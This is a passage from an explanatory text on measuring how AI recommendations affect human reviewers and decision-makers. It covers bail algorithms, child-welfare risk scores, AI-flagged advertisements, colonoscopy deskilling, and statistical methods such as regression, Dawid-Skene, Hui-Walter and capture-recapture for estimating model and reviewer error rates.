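Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without the recommendation and release 740 people, of whom 600 behave and 140 don't. In another 1,000 cases with the recommendation, they release 750 people, of whom 620 behave and 130 don't. Harmful releases fall by 10. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released, so releasing 20 more of them means setting needless bail for 20 fewer. Wrong decisions therefore fall by 30 per 1,000, regardless of how many people in each group would have behaved if released.

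Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in wrong decisions between judges with and without the recommendation. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider evidence from courts and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The researchers never let the algorithm decide alone, but they could still put limits on how well it would have done. In 943 cases, the judge didn't see the recommendation. The judge and algorithm agreed in 659 of these, so they were either both right or both wrong. In 195, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. In the remaining 89, the judge set cash bail against the recommendation, so nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond.

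Suppose 5% of the 195 (about ten people) went on to commit a violent crime, the same rate as in the whole trial. The algorithm would have been right about those ten and wrong about the other 185. Even if the judge was wrong about all 89 unknown cases, the algorithm alone would have made 86 more mistakes than the judge (185 − 10 − 89).

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same logic to calculate their limits, and narrowed them by using both groups of cases. They found that the algorithm alone would have set needless bail substantially more often than the judges, and would have made more mistakes overall when predicting violent crime. They also used the trial to assess a large language model that was not part of it, which was possible because anyone can compute what another system would have recommended in the old cases. The language model also did worse than the judges, though language models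 have improved a great deal since.

The ranking depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If a release that leads to a violent crime is as bad as 20 needless bails, the ten crimes in the example outweigh the 185 needless bails, and the judge no longer clearly does better. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method lets the analyst vary this ratio and see where the conclusion changes.

A bookkeeping firm could run the same kind of trial by leaving the suggested account blank on a random half of its invoices. The results would be easier to analyse than the bail study's, because an auditor can check every invoice.

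### Judgements made without the output

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but the people deciding them never see its output. The 943 bail cases without a recommendation amount to a silent trial, so the 69.9% agreement in those cases can't be due to the algorithm's influence. A firm can run a silent trial before launch, have an auditor grade a sample, and learn the error rates of both the model and the staff on the same work, without any risk to clients.

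After launch, the firm can keep running the old version silently. If its graded error rate stays at 10% while approval of its visible output rises, the model and the difficulty of the work are unlikely causes, and the firm should look at how people review.

A silent trial is harder to run with an agent that works in several steps. An agent that edits a file, runs the tests and then fixes what failed needs the result of each step before it can take the next. The team would have to run the agent on a separate copy of the system, and the copy would soon differ from the one people are working on.

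Silent trials and random hiding show only the model's average influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which uses the Dane County data, points out that when a judge agrees with a recommendation, researchers generally don't know what that judge would have decided without it. Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the output provides this information.

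Suppose a bookkeeper chooses an account for each of 1,000 invoices, then sees the model's choice and gives a final answer. They differ on 150 invoices, and she switches to the model's answer on 90. The log alone shows only that she changed 9% of her entries after seeing the model's choice. An audit of the 150 finds that the model was right on 80, she was right on 60, and both were wrong on 10. If she switched on 60 invoices where the model was right, 25 where she was right and 5 where both were wrong, then switching corrected 60 entries and introduced 25 errors, a net gain of 35 correct entries. Chanda and colleagues' figure for physicians who kept a right answer despite wrong AI advice came from records of this kind.

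Ghanem recommends logging the share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the model's, and how often the two differed. He predicts that reviewers who see the model's verdict first will share more of its blind spots, and would count the prediction as refuted if the order made no difference. Nobody has yet tested it with his measure, though he cites evidence that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance on AI.

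If he is right, the design improves review but distorts the measurement, because reviewers who commit first are more careful than they would be in ordinary work. It also uses the time the model was supposed to save. A team could limit both problems by requiring a first judgement on a random 5% of items. Comparing audited final answers on those items with audited final answers on the rest would show how much the requirement changes the results.

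### Advertisements reviewed with the AI findings hidden

In a blind second review, another person judges an item without seeing the first verdict. The sample should include approved items. If the second reviewer also doesn't see the model's findings, comparing the two verdicts shows what the findings add, but only when the reviewers are otherwise alike.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews made with and without AI findings at Anoki, a company that generates 15-second product advertisements. AI checkers flag possible faults in each scene, such as a garbled label or an invented suitcase wheel. Reviewers accept or reject each finding and add faults that the checkers missed. The comparison covered 60 advertisements with 280 scenes. In 58% of the scenes, most reviewers who saw the findings marked the product wrong. Two people who later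 reviewed the same advertisements with the findings hidden marked it wrong in 26% of scenes on average.

One of these two reviewers had also taken part in the first round. That reviewer marked 57% of scenes when the findings were on screen and 19% two weeks later when they weren't, so differences between people can't explain the whole gap.

The hidden review always came second, so the comparison mixes the effect of hiding the findings with the effect of reviewing the same advertisements again. Agarwaal and colleagues reasonably argue that remembering the findings would have narrowed the gap, but boredom would have widened it. In the hidden session, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20. With findings on screen, the same reviewer had marked 61% and 59%. Fading attention may therefore account for some of this reviewer's gap, but the gap was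 already large in the first 20 advertisements, and the other reviewer's marks didn't decline.

The screen also made faults easier to report when findings were visible, since one click copied a finding into the reviewer's answer. More time didn't make up for the missing findings. When findings were hidden and the review took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with findings visible, reviewers still marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the first-round majority on the same advertisements.

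Either the findings helped reviewers see real faults, or reviewers accepted false ones. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of each occurred, because they have no independent labels for these advertisements. For comparison, people who hadn't seen the checker's output labelled 120 other scenes. The product checker flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 clean ones.

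The checker flagged 68% of scenes in the 60 advertisements. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the checker's error rates from the labelled set, gives a rough estimate that 62% of scenes had defects, with a 95% interval at least as wide as 45% to 78%. This is much closer to the share of scenes reviewers marked with the checker's findings than to the share they marked without them, which suggests that many of the extra marks were right. But if the checker wrongly flagged 60% of clean scenes in these advertisements, rather than 33% as in the labelled set, the defect rate would be about 27%, almost exactly the share that unaided reviewers marked.

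The two unaided reviewers barely agreed with each other about the product, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). A blind second opinion is therefore a poor substitute for a correct answer. When output is persuasive but wrong, a second reader may also make the same mistake as the first, so the second review has to include a check against something other than the output.

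### A glitch in child-welfare scores

A software fault sometimes creates a contrast that no one would be allowed to set up deliberately. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

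After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers referred for investigation almost 60% of those with a score that was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They closed 34% of all cases labelled mandatory and 43% of those that should not have had the label, so the rate for correctly labelled cases must have been below 34%.

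The workers' extra investigations also seem to have been justified. In that score range, investigators opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of other investigations. These outcomes exist only for cases that workers chose to investigate.

This is encouraging evidence that people can resist a wrong score, in contrast to the automation bias trials described earlier. But the call workers were better placed than many reviewers because they heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

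However, the glitch did not affect cases at random. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts the score most for families with a long history, and workers could see that history themselves. They may have investigated these cases because the records looked worrying, without noticing anything odd about the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the glitch for earlier cases, so they couldn't check how workers had treated similar families before the tool was introduced. A randomised trial would settle this, but deliberately showing false scores in child-abuse cases would be unethical.

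The county investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after the launch, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for. But among cases whose corrected score warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

### When "without the model" is no longer the baseline

All comparisons with hidden output rely on reviewers working on the hidden items as they would if the model had never been introduced. But using a model can change how people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a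 change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

If doctors lose skill, a comparison of their work with and without AI will overstate the benefit. Suppose they find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, and a year later in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A randomised trial in that year would correctly measure a gain of six percentage points from AI, although patients are no better off than before it arrived.

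Exposure can also make the benefit look too small. A judge who sees risk scores in half of all cases may learn which facts the formula weighs heavily and apply them in the other half. Decisions made without scores would then resemble those made with them, and the 5.6-point difference in Dane County would understate the algorithm's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed this didn't happen and restricted their analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more credible.

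A silent trial before launch gives a baseline that the model can't have affected. Comparing it with later results on hidden items shows whether unaided performance has changed, as long as the cases are of similar difficulty. The team can also assign individual reviewers or whole groups to work either with or without the model, so that nobody switches between the two, but this needs many more people. If reviewers' own approval rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing five reviewers with five others gives a margin of error of at least 12 points, which is too wide to detect a two-point effect.

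Version comparisons have a similar problem. Reviewers who see output from both good and bad versions may become suspicious of all of it, including the good version's. The autumn figure of 88% applies to a queue that contained both versions, so approval might rise further once the old one is gone.

### What the log has to record

None of these comparisons is possible later if the software didn't store the necessary facts at the time.

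| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings, since a product name can stay the same while the model changes |
| What was shown, and when | The text, score or finding on the reviewer's screen and the time it appeared, plus any output that the software computed but hid |
| Assignment probability | The chance that this item had of getting this version or condition |
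| Reviewer | A stable identifier for the person |
| Order | The item's position in the session, and whether the person had seen it before |
| First judgement | The reviewer's own answer and its time, where the design asks for one |
| Final verdict | Approval, rejection or the exact edit |

Agarwaal and colleagues didn't record the model version in some early tests of their product checker, so they can't rule out that a model change explains part of the differences they found. Several of their checkers also use model names that the provider can switch to a newer model at any time. In Allegheny County, the analysis was possible only because researchers could compare the score the worker saw with the score that should have been shown.

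The assignment probability is easy to forget because it isn't a fact about the item or the reviewer. Suppose a cautious team sends a new version half of its 500 easy tasks but only a tenth of its 500 hard ones. Reviewers approve 95% of the output on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, whichever version produced it. The new version handles 250 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, so its approval rate is 89%. The old version handles 250 easy tasks and 450 hard ones, so its rate is 72.5%. The new version looks almost 17 points better, although the two are equally good.

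Weighting each item by the inverse of its assignment probability removes the difference. Each easy item from the new version counts as two (1/0.5) and each hard one as ten (1/0.1), so its 300 items stand for 500 easy and 500 hard tasks. The approval rate is then 77.5% for both the new version and the old one. If the team changes the shares during the trial, for instance by sending more work to the new version each week, an analyst needs the probability that applied on the day each item was assigned.

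## Estimating model and reviewer effects from ordinary logs

Many teams have never run a randomised comparison or planted a test item, and have only a log of who reviewed what, when, and with what verdict. Statistical methods can still estimate model and reviewer effects from such a log, but each method replaces the missing experiment with an assumption that the log usually can't confirm.

### Regression with reviewer and version terms

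A regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others fixed. For approvals, analysts often use a logistic model. If p is the probability that a reviewer approves an item, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + reviewer term + item-type term + version term

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of approval. Each reviewer, type of item and version of the model has its own term, and lenient reviewers have higher terms. If the new version's term is 0.5 higher than the old one's, the odds of approval are about 1.65 times as high. A reviewer who approved 60% of the old version's items would then approve 71% of the new one's, and a reviewer who approved 90% would approve 94%.

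The regression can correct for changes in staffing. In the earlier example, a strict reviewer handed most of the queue to a lenient one while the AI model got worse, and overall approval rose. The regression would show that the AI model got worse, because both people reviewed items before and after the change.

Ordinary logs can't separate model effects from reviewer effects unless some reviewers have reviewed more than one version of the model. Suppose Ana reviewed only the old version and approved 60% of its items, while Ben reviewed only the new version and approved 90%. The new version might be much better, or Ben might be much more lenient, and both explanations fit the log equally well.

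Suppose Carol reviewed the same type of item from both versions and approved 70% from the old and 80% from the new. Her log odds of approval rose by 0.54, which the regression uses as its estimate of the version's effect. It then predicts that Ana would approve 72% of the new version's items. By this estimate, 12 of the 30 points between Ana and Ben come from the version and 18 from the difference between the two people.

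The estimate now depends entirely on Carol. If she became less careful between the two versions, the regression would attribute the resulting rise in her approvals to the new version. The overlap can also be indirect. If one person reviewed versions 1 and 2 and another reviewed versions 2 and 3, we can compare versions 1 and 3, but each extra link adds uncertainty.

The model also assumes that a new version shifts every reviewer's log odds of approval by the same amount. If the update mainly produces tidier code, approvals will rise more for a reviewer who cares about style than for one who cares about tests. A higher version term means that reviewers approve more of that version's items, possibly only because its errors are harder to spot.

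Effects are also hard to estimate for reviewers with few reviews. A 30% approval rate over 17 items has a margin of error of about 22 points, and the best-fitting term for a reviewer who never approves anything is minus infinity. Yu and colleagues therefore left 57 of their 400 code reviewers out of their regressions, including five who approved everything and might have been rubber-stamping.

A multilevel model can include such people. It pulls each reviewer's estimate towards the group average, most strongly for people with few reviews. The usual form assumes that a reviewer's leniency is unrelated to which versions and items they review, which is false if a manager gives the new version to the strictest staff.

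### Experience, date and version

The regression so far assumes that each reviewer's standard never changes, which is often exactly what the team wants to find out. An analyst can add a term for the reviewer's experience and another for the calendar date. Suppose everyone starts reviewing in January, works at a steady pace and receives a new version of the model every month. After t months, the reviewers have t months of experience, the date has advanced by t months, and the model has had t updates. If the effects per month are b for experience, c for date and d for version, then

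ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + (b + c + d) × t

The log determines only the sum b + c + d. If the sum is 0.3, reviewers may be relaxing while the model stays the same (b = 0.3), or the model may be improving while reviewers stay the same (d = 0.3). Reviewers could also be relaxing quickly while the model gets worse (b = 0.5, d = −0.2). All three cases predict the same approvals, so collecting more data of this kind doesn't help distinguish them.

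If the regression has a separate term for each reviewer, hiring people at different times doesn't separate the effect of experience from the effect of date, even though newcomers and veterans review on the same day. A reviewer's months of experience equal the review date minus the start date. The start date never changes, so the reviewer's own term absorbs it. Experience and date therefore rise by the same amount for every reviewer. Demographers have the same difficulty with age, calendar year and year of birth.

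Comparing newcomers directly with veterans, without reviewer terms, works only if people hired at different times were equally strict at the same stage of experience. It also fails if strict reviewers tend to leave, because the remaining veterans would be more lenient on average even if nobody had changed.

Measuring experience in reviews completed rather than months helps a little to separate it from date, because people work at uneven speeds. But if the correlation between experience and date is 0.98, each estimated effect has about 25 times the variance it would have if they were uncorrelated, since 1/(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 25. The analyst would need about 25 times as many reviews for the same precision.

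A sudden release makes model and reviewer effects easier to separate. Suppose approval rises by one point a month from January to May, then jumps by four points on 1 June, when a new version replaces the old one. Reviewers are unlikely to become that much more habituated overnight, so the release probably caused the jump. The slow rise before it could come from changes in the reviewers, the cases or, if the vendor makes unannounced updates, the model.

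This reading assumes that nothing else, such as the approval screen, changed on 1 June, and that hearing about the upgrade didn't make reviewers less careful. If teams get the new version on different dates, an analyst can also compare teams with and without it in the same week. That comparison is most convincing if the dates are assigned at random, and misleading if the teams with the easiest work get the new version first.

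### Skill and threshold among radiologists

A regression can correctly show that one reviewer objects more than another without showing why. The stricter reviewer may have a lower threshold for objecting, or may be worse at telling correct output from incorrect output. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) write in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that standard approaches assume such differences come only from preferences, meaning where people set their threshold. They developed a method that also allows for differences in skill and applied it to radiologists diagnosing pneumonia.

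The method needs near-random assignment. If patients go to whichever radiologist is on duty, each radiologist in a hospital should see about the same share of patients with pneumonia. For each radiologist, the researchers used the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia and the share who left without a diagnosis but later turned out to have it.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. If the radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds for diagnosis, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer, so their skill must have differed. Their estimates suggest that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a needless diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists therefore set a lower threshold.

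The same reasoning applies to bookkeepers. Suppose two of them each review many thousands of entries drawn at random from the same queue, and the firm eventually finds every error they miss.

| Per 1,000 entries | First bookkeeper | Second bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 150 |
| Escaped errors | 60 | 80 |

Both received the same number of wrong entries, so the second bookkeeper caught 20 fewer errors per 1,000. She also made 50 more overrides, so 70 more of her overrides were needless. These differences hold whatever the model's error rate is, and they show that the second bookkeeper is both less skilled and quicker to object.

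The two records also put the error rate between 8% and 16%. At least 80 entries per 1,000 were wrong, since that many errors got past the second bookkeeper. At most 160 were wrong, since the first bookkeeper missed 60 and can't have caught more than the 100 she overrode. The first bookkeeper's catch rate is therefore between 25% and 62.5%. Chan and colleagues call this kind of result *partially identified*, because the data limit the answer to a range. If the error range after an upgrade were 3% to 7%, the model must have improved or the entries must have become easier, whether or not the reviewers changed.

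The range is wrong if some errors are never found. If the firm finds only half of them, the true numbers of escaped errors are 120 and 160, and the error rate is between 16% and 22%. The second bookkeeper would still look less skilled, but only if errors are found equally often for both. An unusually alert client could reverse the comparison by finding more of one bookkeeper's errors.

Few review systems assign cases at random. The bookkeepers in Sinha and Pandey's data mostly kept the same clients, so one person's entries may have been harder than another's. In many software teams, people choose what to review or take the code they know best. Software that gives the next item to the next free person comes much closer to random assignment, as long as nobody can skip difficult items.

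### Dawid and Skene's model

If several people review the same items independently, an analyst can estimate each reviewer's accuracy without knowing which items were wrong. Sinha and Pandey trace this work to a model Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The model assumes that each item is either right or wrong, that each reviewer has a fixed catch rate and false-rejection rate, and that reviewers make mistakes independently.

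The calculation begins with a rough guess about whether each item is wrong, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each reviewer's two rates from those guesses, then uses the rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be wrong. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The results can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 10% of items are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct items, while two careless colleagues each catch 40% and reject 20%. The careful reviewer rejects an item that both colleagues approve. Her objection is 16 times as likely if the item is wrong (80/5), and each colleague's approval is 0.75 times as likely (60/80). The odds that the item is wrong start at 1 to 9 and become

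1/9 × 16 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 1

The item is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, although a majority vote would count it as correct.

Three reviewers provide just enough data to solve for the unknowns. If each reviewer either approves or rejects an output, their verdicts can form eight patterns, such as "approve, approve, reject". The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them can vary freely. This matches the number of unknowns, which is also seven: the error rate, three catch rates and three false-rejection rates. Two reviewers provide only three free shares for five unknowns, so the calculation has no unique answer.

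To estimate reviewer effects, the analyst needs the individual verdicts. Sinha and Pandey tried to estimate each bookkeeper's contribution to a model trained on everyone's decisions, using a sample of 120 bookkeeper-client pairs. The estimates were unrelated to any measure of reviewer quality and only weakly related to the number of reviews (a correlation of 0.24). Their explanation is that the model in effect learns the majority verdict for each recurring kind of transaction, and removing one person's decisions rarely changes that verdict.

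### Hui and Walter's result

Two checks can be enough to estimate error rates if both cover two groups of items with different error rates. Hui and Walter (1980) proved this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. In an accounting firm, the two checks could be a bookkeeper and a program that compares each entry with the client's past entries, and the groups could be routine and complex entries. The bookkeeper would have to decide before seeing the program's result.

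For each group with error rate e, the model predicts these shares, where s₁ and f₁ are the bookkeeper's catch rate and false-rejection rate, and s₂ and f₂ are the program's:

- both object: e·s₁·s₂ + (1 − e)·f₁·f₂
- only the bookkeeper objects: e·s₁·(1 − s₂) + (1 − e)·f₁·(1 − f₂)
- only the program objects: e·(1 − s₁)·s₂ + (1 − e)·(1 − f₁)·f₂

The share where neither objects follows from the other three, so each group gives three free shares. Two groups give six, which matches the number of unknowns (two error rates, two catch rates and two false-rejection rates).

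| Number of entries | Routine | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Both object | 105 | 390 |
| Only the bookkeeper objects | 105 | 150 |
| Only the program objects | 235 | 370 |
| Neither objects | 1,555 | 1,090 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The equations can be solved from these counts without anyone establishing which entries were wrong. They give error rates of 10% for routine entries and 40% for complex ones. The bookkeeper catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct entries, and the program catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct entries.

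The equations have a second solution, in which "right" and "wrong" swap places. The error rates are then 90% and 60%, and the bookkeeper rejects 60% of correct entries but only 5% of wrong ones. The analyst can dismiss this solution by assuming that the bookkeeper rejects wrong entries more often than correct ones. If the two groups have the same error rate, the second group adds no information and the equations have infinitely many solutions.

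Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The sanatorium study also reported results for 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, of whom the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The two sets of figures match well, but they come partly from the same study, and the conditions were unusually favourable because the tests were very accurate and the groups had very different disease rates. Hui and Walter also got similar answers by treating one test as perfect.

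The method also assumes that each check is equally accurate in both groups, which *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists among its basic assumptions. Suppose the bookkeeper catches 60% of errors in routine entries but only 40% in complex ones, and everything else stays the same. The equations then give error rates of 18% and 45%, when the true rates are 10% and 40%. They also estimate her catch rate at 36%, lower than her true rate for either kind of entry.

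For the same reason, a team can't use the months before and after a model upgrade as its two groups. The calculation would assume that reviewers caught the same share of errors in both periods, and the team is trying to find out whether they did. The team could instead solve the equations separately for each period, using routine and complex entries as the two groups, and compare the results.

Shared blind spots distort the estimates even more. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 routine entries and 200 of the complex ones follow an outdated tax rule that the bookkeeper also believes and that appears in the client's past entries, so both checks treat them exactly as they treat correct entries. The counts in the table could be the same, and the equations would still give error rates of 10% and 40%, although the true rates would be 15% and 50%. The bookkeeper's true catch rate would be about 42% for routine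 entries and 49% for complex ones, compared with an estimate of 60%. Because the model has six unknowns and is fitted to six shares, it would fit perfectly, and the analyst would have no remaining data to test it.

Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that estimates of this kind make two observers who tend to make the same mistakes look more accurate than they are, and a third who works independently look less accurate. If a firm compares a bookkeeper with two AI checkers built on the same language model, the checkers may look excellent and the bookkeeper poor mainly because the checkers agree with each other.

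### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates how many errors everyone missed. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many animals in a second catch are marked. In a review system, two people independently check the same batch of work, and an error both find corresponds to a recaptured animal.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the 30 errors on the second list are half of all the errors, the total is 60:

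total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together, the two reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so both missed an estimated 10. With numbers this small, the 95% interval for the total is about 50 to 70, so they may have missed anywhere from none to about 20. Someone also has to confirm that every listed item is a real error, because false alarms make the estimate too high. Two reviewers seldom raise the same false alarm, so false alarms lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap.

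The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose the batch contains 90 errors, of which 15 are obvious to everyone and 75 are subtle. The first reviewer finds all the obvious ones and a third of the subtle ones, 40 in total. The second finds all the obvious ones and a fifth of the subtle ones, 30 in total. Both find the 15 obvious errors and, if they search independently, about five of the same subtle ones. The counts are again 40, 30 and 20, so the formula again gives 60, but the two reviewers have missed 40 errors rather than the 10 this estimate implies.

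The estimate is also too low if the second reviewer can read the first one's comments, as is usual in code review, because that increases the overlap. If the reviewers specialise, for instance with one checking tax and the other supplier names, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method on documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had individually inspected eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. For each document, the researchers estimated the number of defects from the findings of every possible group of two or more inspectors, then compared each estimate with the known total.

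The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough to use, and with three, even the best formula had a typical error of more than 27%. With four or more, formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. The known totals for the NASA documents included defects that developers found later in the project. If some defects were never found, the estimates were even further below the true totals.

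A small error in the estimated total can cause a large error in the estimated number missed. If inspectors have found 50 of 60 defects, an estimate that is 10% too low puts the total at 54. The team would expect four remaining defects when there are ten.

To correct the bias, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam sorted defects into classes before estimating, and concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that this improved the results. Briand and colleagues point out that the participants were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text, not software defects. Another correction is to measure how far the estimates fell short in past inspections and add the same percentage to new ones. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tested this and found theoretical limits, which the data confirmed.

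Most review systems can't have four people independently review every item. A team could cheaply run four AI checkers instead, but checkers built on the same model tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones. The overlap in the errors they find would make the estimate of missed errors too low.
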